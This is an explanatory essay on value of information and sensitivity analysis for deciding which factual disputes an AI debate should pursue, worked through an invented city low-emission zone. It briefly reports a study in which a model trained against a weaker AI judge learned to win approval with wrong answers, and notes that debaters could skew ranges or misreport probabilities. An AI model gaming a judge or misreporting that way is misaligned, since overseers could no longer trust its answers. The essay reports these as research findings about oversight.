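# Value of information and sensitivity analysis for choosing which factual disputes to debate

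## Background: decisions, debates and an example

Value of information measures how much a decision-maker can expect to gain by learning a fact before choosing. In sensitivity analysis, which is simpler, an analyst changes the inputs of a calculation and records how far the result moves. Both belong to decision analysis, which took shape at Harvard and Stanford in the 1960s, and both help separate the open questions that could change a decision from those that could not. AI debate dates from 2018, when three researchers proposed having two AI systems argue in front of a judge so that people could supervise systems too capable to check directly. A debate about a policy raises more factual disputes than any judge has time for, so someone or some rule has to pick the ones worth pursuing, a kind of choice decision analysts have worked on for sixty years.

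### How decision analysis scores an option

A decision analysis separates probabilities, which describe what is likely to be true given current knowledge, from value weights, which set how much one unit of an outcome counts. A value weight might be, for example, the dollar value of avoiding one hospital admission. The decision model combines the two in a formula that scores each option.

To find an option's expected value, an analyst multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds the products (Aleem, Schemitsch and Hanson, 2008, *What is a clinical decision analysis study?*). The expected value is the average result if the same choice were made many times at the same odds. A gamble with a 0.3 chance of winning $10 and a 0.7 chance of winning nothing has an expected value of $3, though no single play pays $3.

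Aleem and colleagues modeled a surgeon's choice between replacing the joint and fixing the bone with screws when an elderly patient breaks the neck of the thigh bone. They built the model from a literature search and surveys, and assigned a value to each state of health the patient might end up in. In the model, replacement was the better choice over a fairly wide range of inputs. The complication rate affected the result most, followed by the rate of repeat operations.

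Smith and von Winterfeldt (2004), in *Decision Analysis in Management Science*, trace the foundations of decision analysis to 1738, when the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli observed that people who buy insurance are not maximizing expected money. He proposed that they maximize expected utility, a measure of what a sum is worth to its owner, which grows more slowly than the sum itself. In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived this rule from axioms about preferences among gambles, and in 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage extended it to cases where the probabilities are not given. The economist Maurice Allais had challenged the axioms in 1953 with an example in which many people's choices violated them. Savage also violated them, but he then changed his choice and kept the theory. Ronald Howard of Stanford coined the name "decision analysis" in 1966, and Howard Raiffa of Harvard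 published a textbook on it two years later.

The most useful idea for debate in this history is Savage's reading of probability as a measure of one person's belief. Nobody can run the same city a thousand times and count how often a policy works, but a person can still assign a probability of 0.4 to a disputed claim, and an analyst can calculate with that number.

### The low-emission zone

Suppose a city is deciding whether to create a low-emission zone, an area that charges or bars the most polluting vehicles. The city and its figures are invented, and the arithmetic is simple enough to check by hand. All amounts are in millions of dollars a year. An option's score is its net benefit, meaning its weighted gains minus its weighted losses, compared with doing nothing, so "no zone" scores 0.

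Four facts are in dispute. They are independent, which means that learning one of them gives no clue about the others.

| Disputed fact | Possible answers | Probabilities | Effect on net benefit | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital admissions the zone avoids | 100 or 20 | 0.4 and 0.6 | +10 or +2 | +5.2 |
| Cost of running the zone | 3 or 5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | −3 or −5 | −4.0 |
| Trade that shops lose | 4 or nothing | 0.25 and 0.75 | −4 or 0 | −1.0 |
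| Worth of the visitors it brings | 5 or nothing | 0.1 and 0.9 | +5 or 0 | +0.5 |
| **Net benefit of the zone** | | | | **+0.7** |

Each avoided admission counts as 0.1, or $100,000. With that weight, the first row is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 2 = 5.2. The total is 5.2 − 4 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.7, so the zone is narrowly the better option.

The other three rows are already in dollars, but they still depend partly on value weights. The model counts a dollar of lost trade the same as a dollar from the city budget, and a shopkeeper might reasonably object to that.

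The zone has a positive expected value even though the probability that it leaves the city worse off than no zone is about 0.55. That figure is the total probability of the losing combinations among the sixteen that four facts with two answers each can make. The expected value is positive because the gains are larger than the losses, with +12 for the best combination and −7 for the worst. A city that especially wants to avoid bad outcomes could score them with a utility function like Bernoulli's. The example uses expected dollars, which seems fair for a government that makes many decisions of this size.

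### One calculation, two opinions

Suppose a shopkeeper agrees with the city about everything except the chance of 100 avoided admissions, which the shopkeeper puts at 0.2 instead of 0.4. The expected health gain falls from 5.2 to 3.6, net benefit falls to −0.9, and the shopkeeper prefers no zone. The two sides used the same formula, so they know which number they disagree about, and both would accept that hospital records are relevant to it. Without the formula, they would probably argue about whether the zone is a good idea, with no obvious place to start.

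A disagreement about weights is different. If a resident gives an avoided admission a weight of 0.05, the zone scores −1.9, and no hospital record can show that this weight is mistaken. Bedi, Yoden and Pandya (2026) explain in *Contributions of decision science to ethical priority-setting in climate and health research* that choosing the outcomes and their weights is a normative judgment, and that the method then recommends whichever option best meets the objective. They also show that a weight can easily look like a technical detail. Dutch guidelines for evaluating health treatments, for example, discount future costs at 4% a year and future health at 1.5%, so health counts for more relative to money the further ahead the analyst looks.

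When people cannot agree on weights, *Using decision analysis to support implementation planning in research and practice* suggests listing each expected outcome separately in a table instead of combining them into a single score. This is honest, but it doesn't settle which disputed fact deserves attention first, because a fact affects the decision only through the weights given to the outcomes it bears on.

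A more radical objection, from *Managing Values in Science* (2025), is that nobody can in practice give scientists values as a separate input, because values already guide how scientists build their representations and which purported facts they endorse. For instance, somebody estimating how many admissions the zone avoids has to decide how many days after a smoggy morning a hospital visit still counts. The objection seems right about the estimates, but it is weaker against the arithmetic, because a stated weight of 0.1 is at least a value judgment that the shopkeeper can see and dispute.

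### AI debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), then at OpenAI, proposed the method in *AI safety via debate*. Two AI models each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Developers train the models by having them play this zero-sum game repeatedly. The method relies on the conjecture that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If it holds, a model does best by telling the truth, even on questions the judge could not have answered alone.

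Their example is a question about where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveler's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debaters follow one line of argument to a statement that the judge can assess, without listing all the merits of Alaska and Bali. A debater who switches to a new answer halfway, such as Hawaii, loses. If both debaters are strong, the single path is evidence about the whole tree of arguments they could have made.

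"Debate" also refers to a technique in which several models discuss a question in rounds and take a majority vote. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) distinguishes this from debate with a judge, which is the only kind relevant here.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested whether debate helps judges in experiments with 507 people on scientific and technological topics that the public knows little about. They chose the statements so that about half of the judges would start from a false general belief. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposite statements, with three turns each of at most 100 words. The human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, while a single adviser arguing for one side produced no gain. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved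 from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%.

Debate looks better as a way of training models. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker AI model as judge. Trained alone, the model soon learned to win the judge's approval with wrong answers. When a critic argued against each solution, the judge's rulings stayed reliable for much longer. The researchers used mathematics because its answers can be checked, but their list of tasks that most need this kind of oversight includes value judgments and trade-offs. A city's choice about a zone is one such task.

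### Recursion and the shortage of attention

Most large claims rest on smaller ones, which are called subclaims if the debaters can argue them separately. Recursion means continuing the debate on one chosen subclaim, which may itself break into subclaims.

Irving and colleagues illustrate recursion with prime numbers. Alice states how many primes there are below a very large number, and how many of them lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half must be false too, and Bob points to that half. They repeat this with the chosen half until one number is left, which takes about thirty steps for a range of a billion numbers. The judge does some addition and subtraction along the way and tests one number for primality at the end.

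Checking every subclaim behind a claim would be impractical. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, consider a social science claim that counts as true if most published papers on the subject are correct and support it, so each paper becomes a subclaim. If there are 99 papers, each resting on 99 subclaims that each rest on 99 more, the tree has 970,299 endpoints. A recursive debate reaches only one of them, or a few if the debaters repeat the process.

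Debate can save a judge a great deal of time. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), motivated by the fact that human time is among the most expensive resources in supervising AI, calculates that a judge needs to read only about 23 bits of a debate about a computation of a million elementary logical steps. Alice writes out every step, Bob names the one he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. But the proof gives both debaters unlimited computing power, so Bob always finds any error. If a real Bob names a correct step instead, the judge will rightly approve it and the false claim will survive. The choice of what to read therefore matters more when the judge reads less. Existing protocols make that choice by various rules, most of them designed to catch a false subclaim.

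In the prime-counting debate, a false subclaim is always worth catching because one wrong count makes the total wrong. In a policy debate, a false claim may not affect which option is better. Alice may defend the zone with a false, overly optimistic claim about visitors, and the zone may still be the better option. Bob could then win the dispute about visitors without giving the city a reason to change its decision.

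### Factual cruxes

The term "crux" comes from a technique for settling disagreements in conversation. In *Double Crux*, an essay for the Center for Applied Rationality, Sabien (2017) advises two people who disagree about a claim A to look for a second claim B such that A is true if B is true and false if B is false. People who disagree about school uniforms, for example, might find that both positions depend on whether uniforms soften class distinctions among students. In an example from LessWrong's reference page on *Double Crux*, two friends disagree about whether a lake is safe to swim in. The one who thinks it is safe would switch sides on learning that it has crocodiles, and the other would switch on learning that it has none.

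A crux in this sense is part of how someone thinks, and people find their cruxes by introspection. With a decision model, we can instead define a factual crux as a disputed fact whose resolution could change which option is best, given the stated value weights. Anyone can check this with arithmetic by setting the fact to each of its possible answers in turn, keeping the other facts at their expected values, and seeing whether the best option changes.

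If the zone avoids only 20 hospital admissions, its net benefit is 2 − 4 − 1 + 0.5 = −2.5, and the city should not build it. If it avoids 100, its net benefit is 5.5, so admissions are a factual crux. Visitors are not a crux, at least when the city considers them alone, because the zone's net benefit is 5.2 if they come and 0.2 if they stay away, which is better than no zone either way. This is easy to miss, since the money at stake over visitors (5) is more than the shops could lose (4), and a public meeting might well spend its time debating visitors.

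Several facts may together change which option wins, even if none would do so alone. Sabien allows for something similar in conversation, where a person may have eight "co-cruxes", any five of which would be enough to change their mind.

The weights belong in the definition because they affect which disputes are cruxes. At 0.1 per admission, the running cost is a crux because the zone scores −0.3 if the cost is 5 and 1.7 if it is 3. At 0.2 per admission, the zone scores 4.9 at the higher cost and 6.9 at the lower, so the city can drop the argument about running costs. A judge who has not yet settled what an admission is worth cannot tell whether the running cost is worth debating.

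## Switchover points and tornado diagrams

Setting a disputed fact to each of its possible answers shows whether it could change the city's choice, but not how far an estimate can move before the choice changes. Debaters usually disagree about estimates, as when one thinks a large health effect is fairly likely and another thinks it is very unlikely. A switchover point is the value of a probability, quantity or weight at which the best option changes, and finding one takes a line or two of algebra.

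### Finding a switchover point

The analyst writes net benefit as a function of one input, holding the other inputs at their expected values, then sets it to zero and solves for that input. Let p be the probability that the zone avoids 100 admissions instead of 20. The expected health gain is 10p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 8p. The other three rows add up to −4 − 1 + 0.5 = −4.5. Net benefit is therefore 8p − 2.5, which is zero when p = 0.3125. The city's estimate is 0.4, so it can fall by almost 0.09 before "no zone" becomes the better option.

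The same steps work for the other facts, with p standing each time for the probability in the first column.

| Probability of | City's estimate | Net benefit | Switchover point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 admissions avoided | 0.4 | 8p − 2.5 | 0.3125 |
| Lost trade | 0.25 | 1.7 − 4p | 0.425 |
| The high running cost | 0.5 | 1.7 − 2p | 0.85 |
| Extra visitors | 0.1 | 0.2 + 5p | none |

For visitors, the switchover point is p = −0.04. A probability cannot be negative, so no estimate of the chance of extra visitors can change the choice.

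Government analysts call a switchover point a switching value. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the British government's guide to appraising public spending, requires analysts to calculate switching values for at least their preferred option. In a worked example from HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026), a project has benefits of £3.54 million, operating costs of £958,000 and an initial investment of £2 million. The benefits minus the operating costs come to £2.582 million, so the investment could overrun by 29% before the project stopped being worth doing.

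Sensitivity analysis also helps groups that disagree about the inputs. *Aiding Lay Decision Making Using a Cognitive Competencies Approach* (Maule and Maule, 2016) describes a group changing an assessment to reflect a member's different view and seeing how this affects the choice. Suppose two debaters accept the rest of the city's model but put the probability of the large health effect at 0.35 and 0.9. The zone scores 0.3 on the first estimate and 4.7 on the second, so both should want the zone, and their dispute about this probability is not decision-relevant. Two debaters at 0.30 and 0.35 do have a decision-relevant dispute, because the zone scores −0.1 on the lower estimate and 0.3 on the higher.

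The debater at 0.35 could still learn something useful, since firm evidence that the zone avoids only 20 admissions would reverse the choice. But the two debaters can skip arguing over whose estimate is better.

### The switchover for the value weight

Weights have switchover points too. The city expects the zone to avoid 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 20 = 52 admissions a year. If avoiding one admission is worth w million dollars, the net benefit is 52w − 4.5 million dollars, which is zero when w is about 0.0865, or $86,500 per admission. Someone who accepts all the city's probabilities and still opposes the zone must either value an avoided admission at less than that or care about something the model leaves out.

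This gives a fairly simple way to separate a dispute over facts from one over values. We put only the opponent's probabilities into the city's model and see whether the choice changes, then do the same with only the opponent's weights. By this test, the shopkeeper's dispute with the city is over facts and the resident's is over values. Some people will be in between. For someone with a probability of 0.35 and a weight of 0.09, the zone scores −0.18, although neither change alone would reverse the city's choice. That person would come to support the zone if the city persuaded them about either hospitals or what health is worth.

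Changing the weight also shifts the switchover points for the facts. At the resident's weight of 0.05, net benefit is 4p − 3.5 and the health switchover moves from 0.3125 to 0.875. The debaters at 0.35 and 0.9 are then on opposite sides of it, so the resident has a reason to listen to an argument that the city could skip. Below a weight of 0.045, the zone has a negative net benefit even if it certainly avoids 100 admissions, and above 0.225 it has a positive one even if it certainly avoids only 20. Evidence about admissions is no use to people with weights outside those limits, at least while the other facts stay at their expected values.

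HM Treasury recommends a version of this for benefits that analysts cannot price. The analysts estimate what the benefit would have to be worth for the project to break even, then explain whether past evidence makes that value likely. This is often easier than naming a price, because a rough idea of the benefit's value may be enough to tell whether it is above or below the break-even value.

People don't need to agree on a weight when the switchover point is far outside the range they dispute. Weiss (2026), in *Cost-effectiveness of capivasertib plus abiraterone for PTEN-deficient metastatic hormone-sensitive prostate cancer*, calculated that adding a new cancer drug to standard treatment costs about $1.25 million more per patient and gains 0.4 of a year in full health. The drug is worth its list price only if a payer values a year in full health at about $3.1 million or more. Payers who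 disagree about whether that year is worth $100,000 or $500,000, the highest value Weiss tested, can still agree that the drug is not cost-effective at that price.

### Thresholds in medicine

Doctors have used switchover points, which they call treatment thresholds, since the 1970s. A doctor who is unsure whether a patient has a disease can treat or wait. Treating brings a benefit B if the disease is present and a harm H if it is absent. If p is the probability of disease, the two options are equally good when pB = (1 − p)H, which gives a threshold of p = 1/(1 + B/H). If the benefit is four times the harm, the doctor should treat at any probability above 0.2. The same formula applies to the low-emission zone, which gains 5.5 if the health effect is large and loses 2.5 if it is small. Its threshold is again 1/(1 + 5.5/2.5) = 0.3125.

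Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, extended this to cases where the doctor can order a test first, and derived two thresholds. The doctor should neither test nor treat below the lower threshold, and should treat without testing above the upper one. The test is worth doing only between the two.

*The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains that both thresholds follow from the treatment threshold and the accuracy of the test. Suppose a test is positive for 90% of people with a disease and 10% of people without it. A positive result multiplies the odds of disease by 9, and a negative result divides them by 9. A treatment threshold of 0.2 means odds of 1 to 4. A positive result can raise a patient's odds to that level only if they were at least 1 to 36 before the test, a probability of about 0.03. A negative result can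 bring the odds below that level only if they were less than 9 to 4 before the test, a probability of about 0.69. So the doctor should test patients whose probability of disease is between 3% and 69%, or within a narrower range if the test carries risks.

A passage published by the National Academies Press applies the idea to an exercise test for heart disease. An abnormal result puts the probability of disease at 0.98, and a normal result puts it at 0.76. If a doctor would treat at either probability, the result doesn't affect the treatment. The debaters at 0.35 and 0.9 are in the same position.

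The weights change the treatment threshold. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) multiplies the harm of treatment by how much the patient minds it relative to the disease, so a patient who minds the side effects twice as much as average has a threshold twice as high. Test results change only the probability of disease, which is compared with that threshold.

Djulbegovic and colleagues report that doctors have not used the method widely, partly because the calculated thresholds look implausible next to the ones doctors seem to act on. They suggest double counting as one cause. If doctors define a disease by the event that treatment should prevent, such as a second blood clot, the same event enters the calculation once as a probability and again as an outcome. A city could make a similar mistake by including patients' lost wages in the weight on an admission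 and then listing those wages again as a separate cost. The method also needs a value for the threshold, and according to *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis*, researchers have tried several times to measure it without agreeing on the best way.

Mungan raises a narrower objection in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making*. The classic derivation assumes a test has one fixed accuracy, but many tests produce a graded score, and the best cutoff on that score depends on how likely the disease was before the test. Doctors who ignore this will test too rarely.

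### Lithium and the kidneys

Lithium treats bipolar disorder but can damage the kidneys after decades of use, and psychiatrists have argued about whether the benefit is worth that risk since soon after the drug was licensed. *A decision analysis of long-term lithium treatment* (Werneke, Ott and colleagues, 2012) is a threshold analysis comparing lithium with anticonvulsants, a common alternative, on a scale from 0 for death by suicide to 1 for perfect health. At the start of treatment, lithium scored 0.50 and anticonvulsants 0.42. For patients whose kidneys had already deteriorated after twenty years, continuing lithium scored 0.50 and switching to anticonvulsants scored 0.44.

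They then varied one input at a time. For the patients with damaged kidneys, they found these switchover points:

| Input | Baseline | Range tested | Switch to anticonvulsants if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of unstable illness on lithium | 59% | 20–74% | above 71.4% |
| Risk of unstable illness on anticonvulsants | 69% | 23–74% | below 56.6% |
| Risk of kidney failure if lithium continues | 14% | 0.08–37.5% | above 41.3% |
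| Risk of suicide after switching | 4.1% | 0.6–8.4% | never within the range |

Werneke and colleagues found the kidney switchover only by extending the range they first tested. The risk of kidney failure would have to be almost three times their estimate before stopping lithium became the better choice. At the start of treatment, kidney risk made no difference to the choice, which switched only if the risk of unstable illness on anticonvulsants fell to 47.4% or less.

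So the dispute that mattered most was how well each drug prevents relapse. It was still unresolved because some studies had found the two drugs about equally effective, and Werneke and colleagues made it their research priority.

### Building a tornado diagram

A tornado diagram shows all the one-way results in one chart. In the procedure from *A Primer on Spreadsheet Analytics* (2008), the analyst chooses a low and a high value for each input, calculates the result at both while holding the other inputs fixed, and draws a horizontal bar between the two results. The bars run from longest at the top to shortest at the bottom, forming a funnel, and a vertical line marks the result when every input has its usual value.

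For the zone, the low and high values are the two possible answers to each question, and the vertical line stands at 0.7.

| Bar, from the top | Net benefit runs from | to | Length | Crosses zero? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital admissions | −2.5 | 5.5 | 8 | yes |
| Visitors | 0.2 | 5.2 | 5 | no |
| Lost trade | −2.3 | 1.7 | 4 | yes |
| Running cost | −0.3 | 1.7 | 2 | yes |

O'Reilly's *Figuring Out What Is Important*, a chapter for managers, offers a rule of thumb for reading a tornado diagram. If people disagree about an input near the bottom, it isn't worth more discussion, but if the input is near the top, they have to work through the disagreement. In the zone example, debaters following this rule would discuss visitors second and never get to the running cost, even though the running cost is a crux and visitors are not. A bar's length measures how much money is at stake, but the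 choice depends on whether the bar crosses zero.

In Weiss's tornado diagram for the cancer drug, an extreme case, no bar reaches zero. The drug's price has by far the longest bar, but even with the price 30% lower, treatment has a net loss of more than $800,000 per patient when a year in full health is valued at $150,000.

The rule has some merit, though, because the bar for the running cost only just crosses zero. A city that built the zone and then faced the high cost would lose 0.3, compared with 2.5 for admissions. *Javelin Diagrams* proposes a chart that adds the probability that the decision changes. For the zone, learning the answer would reverse the choice with probability 0.6 for admissions, 0.5 for the running cost, 0.25 for lost trade and 0 for visitors. Ranking by this probability moves the running cost up to second place, which is arguably too high given how little the city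 stands to lose. A good ranking has to combine the chance of a mistake with its size, as the expected value of information does.

A tornado diagram also uses only the two ends of each range, so it can miss what happens in between. *Direction of impact for explainable risk assessment modeling* suggests drawing a curve for each input to fix this. The omission is harmless in the example because net benefit changes in a straight line with every probability, but the daily charge for entering the zone would probably behave differently. If drivers ignore a very low charge and a very high one keeps shoppers away, both ends of the bar could lie below zero even though a moderate charge works well. *Spiderplots versus Tornado Diagrams for Sensitivity Analysis* recommends often using both charts, since a spiderplot draws a line for each input but has room for fewer inputs.

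### Two inputs at once

In a two-way analysis, the analyst varies two inputs together and looks for the combinations at which the best option changes. Let p be the probability of the large health effect and q the probability of lost trade. Net benefit is 8p − 4q − 1.5, so the switchover points form the line p = 0.1875 + 0.5q. The city should build the zone if its estimates of p and q fall above this line.

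The zone scores 0.3 at p = 0.35 with trade unchanged, and also at q = 0.35 with health unchanged. With both p and q at 0.35, it scores −0.1. A debater who won both of these modest points against the zone would therefore change the choice, even though neither point would change it alone.

The line also shows that an irrelevant dispute can become relevant when another estimate changes. If the chance of lost trade rises from 0.25 to 0.45, the health switchover rises to 0.4125. The debaters at 0.35 and 0.9 are then on opposite sides of it, so they disagree about the zone.

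Werneke and colleagues ran two-way and three-way analyses with eleven values for each input. When they varied the risks of kidney failure and relapse on lithium, continuing lithium was the better choice in 90.7% of the combinations. When they varied the same two risks for patients who had stopped lithium, switching to anticonvulsants was better in 60.5%. These percentages are probabilities only if all the combinations are equally likely, and the second overstates the case for switching. The range for relapse on anticonvulsants ran from 23% to 74% around a baseline of 69%, so most of the values tested were much more favorable to anticonvulsants than the evidence was.

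Two-way analysis soon becomes laborious because four inputs make six pairs and twenty make 190. Kozlova and Yeomans (2026), in *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies*, reviewed 131 papers that value the freedom to delay or change an investment. Of these, 66% varied one input at a time and 22% varied two. Only four used global sensitivity analysis, which Kozlova and Yeomans recommend. This method draws random values for all the inputs at once and calculates how much of the variation in the result comes from each.

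Global analysis would help a city whose inputs interact, but the usual measure isn't designed to find cruxes. In the zone example, admissions account for about 71% of the variance in net benefit, lost trade for 14%, visitors for 10% and the running cost for 5%, so visitors still rank above the running cost.

### Combinations, linked facts and chosen ranges

Testing inputs one at a time misses most of their possible combinations. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (2017) represents three inputs as the dimensions of a cube, with the usual values at its center. Moving one input at a time reaches the middle of each face but never a corner. The problem gets worse with more inputs. With ten, a ball that touches the middle of every face contains every point the method can reach, but it fills only about 0.25% of the cube.

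The corners can matter a great deal. *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Uncertain Parameters in Bayesian Networks* (2024) gives an example with two medical tests. Changing the probability of a positive result on one test hardly affects the probability of disease, but raising both increases it steeply. Even the zone, whose effects add up, has such a case. If it avoids only 20 admissions, it scores −3 without the extra visitors and 2 with them. The visitors are not a crux while the health effect is unknown, but they become one if the city learns that the health effect is small.

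One-way analysis also assumes that one input can change while the others stay fixed, which is a poor assumption when the inputs are linked. *Local Polynomial Estimation for Sensitivity Analysis on Models With Correlated Inputs* (2008) warns that treating linked inputs as independent can make the results highly misleading. Suppose that shops lose trade only where the zone removes a lot of traffic, which is also where it avoids 100 admissions. The overall probabilities stay at 0.25 and 0.4, and the zone still scores 0.7. But if we learn that shops will lose trade, we can also infer the large health effect, so the zone scores 10 − 4 − 4 + 0.5 = 2.5. If we learn that they will lose nothing, the chance of the large effect drops to 0.2 and the zone scores 0.1. Lost trade is therefore no longer a crux, and evidence that shops will lose trade now favours building the zone.

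The ranges are the easiest part of a tornado diagram to get wrong or manipulate. Analysts often use a round percentage when they lack data. *A patient costing analysis of Lesotho's cervical cancer screening program* varied every cost by 20% because no published confidence intervals existed. *Economic evaluation of the Liverpool heart failure virtual ward model* varied four inputs by 15%, found that no bar crossed the break-even line, and concluded that uncertainty in those inputs had no impact on the economic conclusions. That follows only if the inputs can't be off by more than 15%. In the zone example, varying the expected running cost of 4 by 15% gives a bar from 0.1 to 1.3, which stays above zero. At 20%, the bar starts at −0.1, so the running cost is a crux again.

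An interested party can choose ranges that suit its case. A supporter of the zone might propose narrow ranges so that no bar crosses zero, and an opponent might widen one to keep an argument going. Even honest planners tend to be optimistic, so HM Treasury tells analysts to raise their cost estimates, by as much as 66% for unusual civil engineering projects. That is more than twice the overrun that the worked example could absorb. A debater might also misreport the probabilities, which is harder to guard against.

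Switchover points offer some protection because they do not depend on the range. The zone breaks even at a running cost of 4.7 whatever range anyone proposes, as long as the other estimates hold. The debaters can then argue about whether a cost above 4.7 is plausible, and the judge can ask for the bills from other cities. A missing input is harder to deal with, because a tornado diagram has bars only for the facts somebody included in the model. Maule and Maule cite research in which people were poor at noticing what had been left out of a diagram of reasons why a car won't start.

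## The value of knowing one fact for certain

Suppose the city could learn, before it chooses, exactly how many hospital admissions the zone would avoid. It would build the zone if the number were 100 and drop it if the number were 20, but without knowing the number it has to make the same choice in both cases. Decision analysts call the average value of learning such a fact the expected value of partial perfect information, or EVPPI. It combines the chance that the answer would change the choice with the size of the loss that the change would avoid.

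### Choosing before and after learning

Let NB(a) be the net benefit of option a, let E stand for an average weighted by the probabilities, and let max stand for the highest score among the options. Without further information, the city can only work out each option's average and take the highest, which gives it max E[NB(a)]. If it could learn every disputed fact first, it would pick the best option in each case, and its average score would be E[max NB(a)]. The expected value of perfect information, or EVPI, is the difference:

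EVPI = E[max NB(a)] − max E[NB(a)]

The two terms differ only in whether the city averages or chooses first. For a single fact x, the city chooses after learning x but still has to average over everything else:

EVPPI(x) = E[max E[NB(a) | x]] − max E[NB(a)]

Here E[NB(a) | x] is the expected net benefit of option a once the city knows x.

For hospital admissions, the zone scores 5.5 if the answer is 100, so the city builds it. If the answer is 20, the zone scores −2.5, so the city doesn't build it and scores 0. The expected score if the city learns the answer before deciding is 0.4 × 5.5 + 0.6 × 0 = 2.2. The best expected score without learning it is 0.7, so the EVPPI is 1.5, or $1.5 million for each year the decision stands.

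To calculate the EVPI, we go through all sixteen combinations of answers. The zone loses money in five of them, and a city that knew all four facts would avoid those losses. Weighted by their probabilities, the losses add up to an EVPI of 1.635. Learning the number of admissions alone is therefore worth almost as much as learning all four facts, though the values of separate facts do not generally add up to the value of the whole set.

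A debate about a fact can at best establish the truth, so it is worth at most that fact's EVPPI. The overall EVPI is a looser limit, because it can include uncertainty that no one can resolve. Straub, Betz and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support*, give the example of an engineer choosing among three protection systems without knowing the highest load the system will face. The EVPI is €2.3 million if it includes the value of knowing that load and €0.92 million if it doesn't. The engineer should use the smaller figure because the load is random, like the worst flood of the next fifty years. The number of visitors to the city may also be partly random, if it depends on the weather.

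### From a Greek scholar to a clairvoyant

Boncompte Pons and Guerrero Manzano (2024), in *The value of perfect information for the problem*, trace the idea to a note on the value of knowledge that Frank Ramsey wrote in 1926. In *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), Raiffa and Schlaifer defined the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) as the price of perfect information. Raiffa (2002) recalls in *Decision Analysis* that Robert Schlaifer was a classical Greek scholar whom Harvard Business School asked to teach statistics when its only statistician retired. Schlaifer taught himself from the standard works and concluded that they were wrong to separate the study of uncertainty from the decisions it was for. Ronald Howard's 1966 paper "Information Value Theory" introduced the term "clairvoyance" for perfect information.

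The usual teaching example also goes back to the 1961 book. In a recent version, a company owns land with a one-in-four chance of containing oil. It can sell the land for $90,000, or it can drill, which brings in $700,000 if there is oil and loses $100,000 if there is none. Drilling has an expected value of $100,000, which is more than the sale price, so the company should drill. If it knew in advance whether there was oil, it would drill a quarter of the time and sell otherwise, for an average of $242,500. The EVPI is the difference, $142,500.

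Boncompte Pons and Guerrero Manzano object that no sensible manager would pay this much for a report, since drilling costs only $100,000 and also reveals whether there is oil. They think averages are a poor guide to a decision a company makes only once, and propose a lower ceiling, here $90,000, so that selling dry land would always cover the cost of the report.

The comparison with drilling leaves out that a company that drills a dry well also loses the chance to sell the land. If the company pays $142,500 for the report and the land is dry, it sells the land and loses $52,500 overall, less than the $100,000 it would lose on the well. If there is oil, it makes $557,500 instead of $700,000. The average is $100,000 with or without the report, because $142,500 is the most the report is worth. The lower ceiling does make sense for a company that could not survive the loss, though a utility function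 like Bernoulli's would deal with that worry more directly.

### Why the value is never negative

Let b be the option that is best now. The proof takes two lines:

1. For every answer x, max E[NB(a) | x] ≥ E[NB(b) | x], because b is one of the options.
2. Averaging both sides over x gives E[max E[NB(a) | x]] ≥ E[NB(b)] = max E[NB(a)], so EVPPI(x) ≥ 0.

A decision-maker can always ignore what they have learned and choose as they would have anyway. The same two lines work for EVPI if x stands for all the facts together. If b remains the best option whatever the answer, the two sides of the first line are always equal and the EVPPI is zero. This is true for visitors, because the zone scores 5.2 if they come and 0.2 if they stay away.

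The result holds on average, so a true answer can still lead to a worse choice in a particular case. If the city learns that the zone would avoid only 20 admissions, it will drop the plan, even though the zone might have been cheap to run, harmless to shops and popular with visitors, and so worth 4. The chance of all this happening is about 2%.

The proof also assumes a single decision-maker. Two homeowners who plan to insure each other against fire would both be worse off if a clairvoyant announced whose house would burn, because the lucky one would withdraw.

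Learning a fact for certain can have zero value for a decision even when experts consider the fact very important. Straub and colleagues compared three possible sites for storing Switzerland's nuclear waste underground, looking only at the risk that erosion would expose the waste within a million years. The rate at which the rock is rising was uncertain and had a large effect on this risk, but faster uplift raised the risk at all three sites, and the same site was the safest at every rate. The value of learning any of the uncertain inputs in the model was zero. Settling a dispute about the uplift rate would therefore not change the choice among these sites, at least on the erosion criterion, which was one of thirteen.

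That conclusion also depends on the list of options. If the Swiss authorities had been willing to reject all three sites when the risk was too high, the rate of uplift could have mattered a great deal. A city that added a smaller zone to its options would have to recalculate all its EVPPIs.

### The four facts in order

EVPPI is the probability that learning the fact changes the choice, multiplied by the average loss that the change avoids. For admissions, that is 0.6 × 2.5 = 1.5, the same answer as before.

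| Disputed fact | Length of tornado bar | Probability of changing the choice | Average loss avoided | EVPPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital admissions | 8 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Lost trade | 4 | 0.25 | 2.3 | 0.575 |
| Running cost | 2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Visitors | 5 | 0 | none | 0 |

Admissions rank first on all three measures. Visitors rank second in the tornado diagram, the running cost ranks second by probability of a change, and lost trade ranks second by EVPPI. Knowing the lost trade for certain is worth almost four times as much as knowing the running cost. The high running cost is more likely than the loss of trade, but a city that built the zone and then lost the shops' trade would lose far more.

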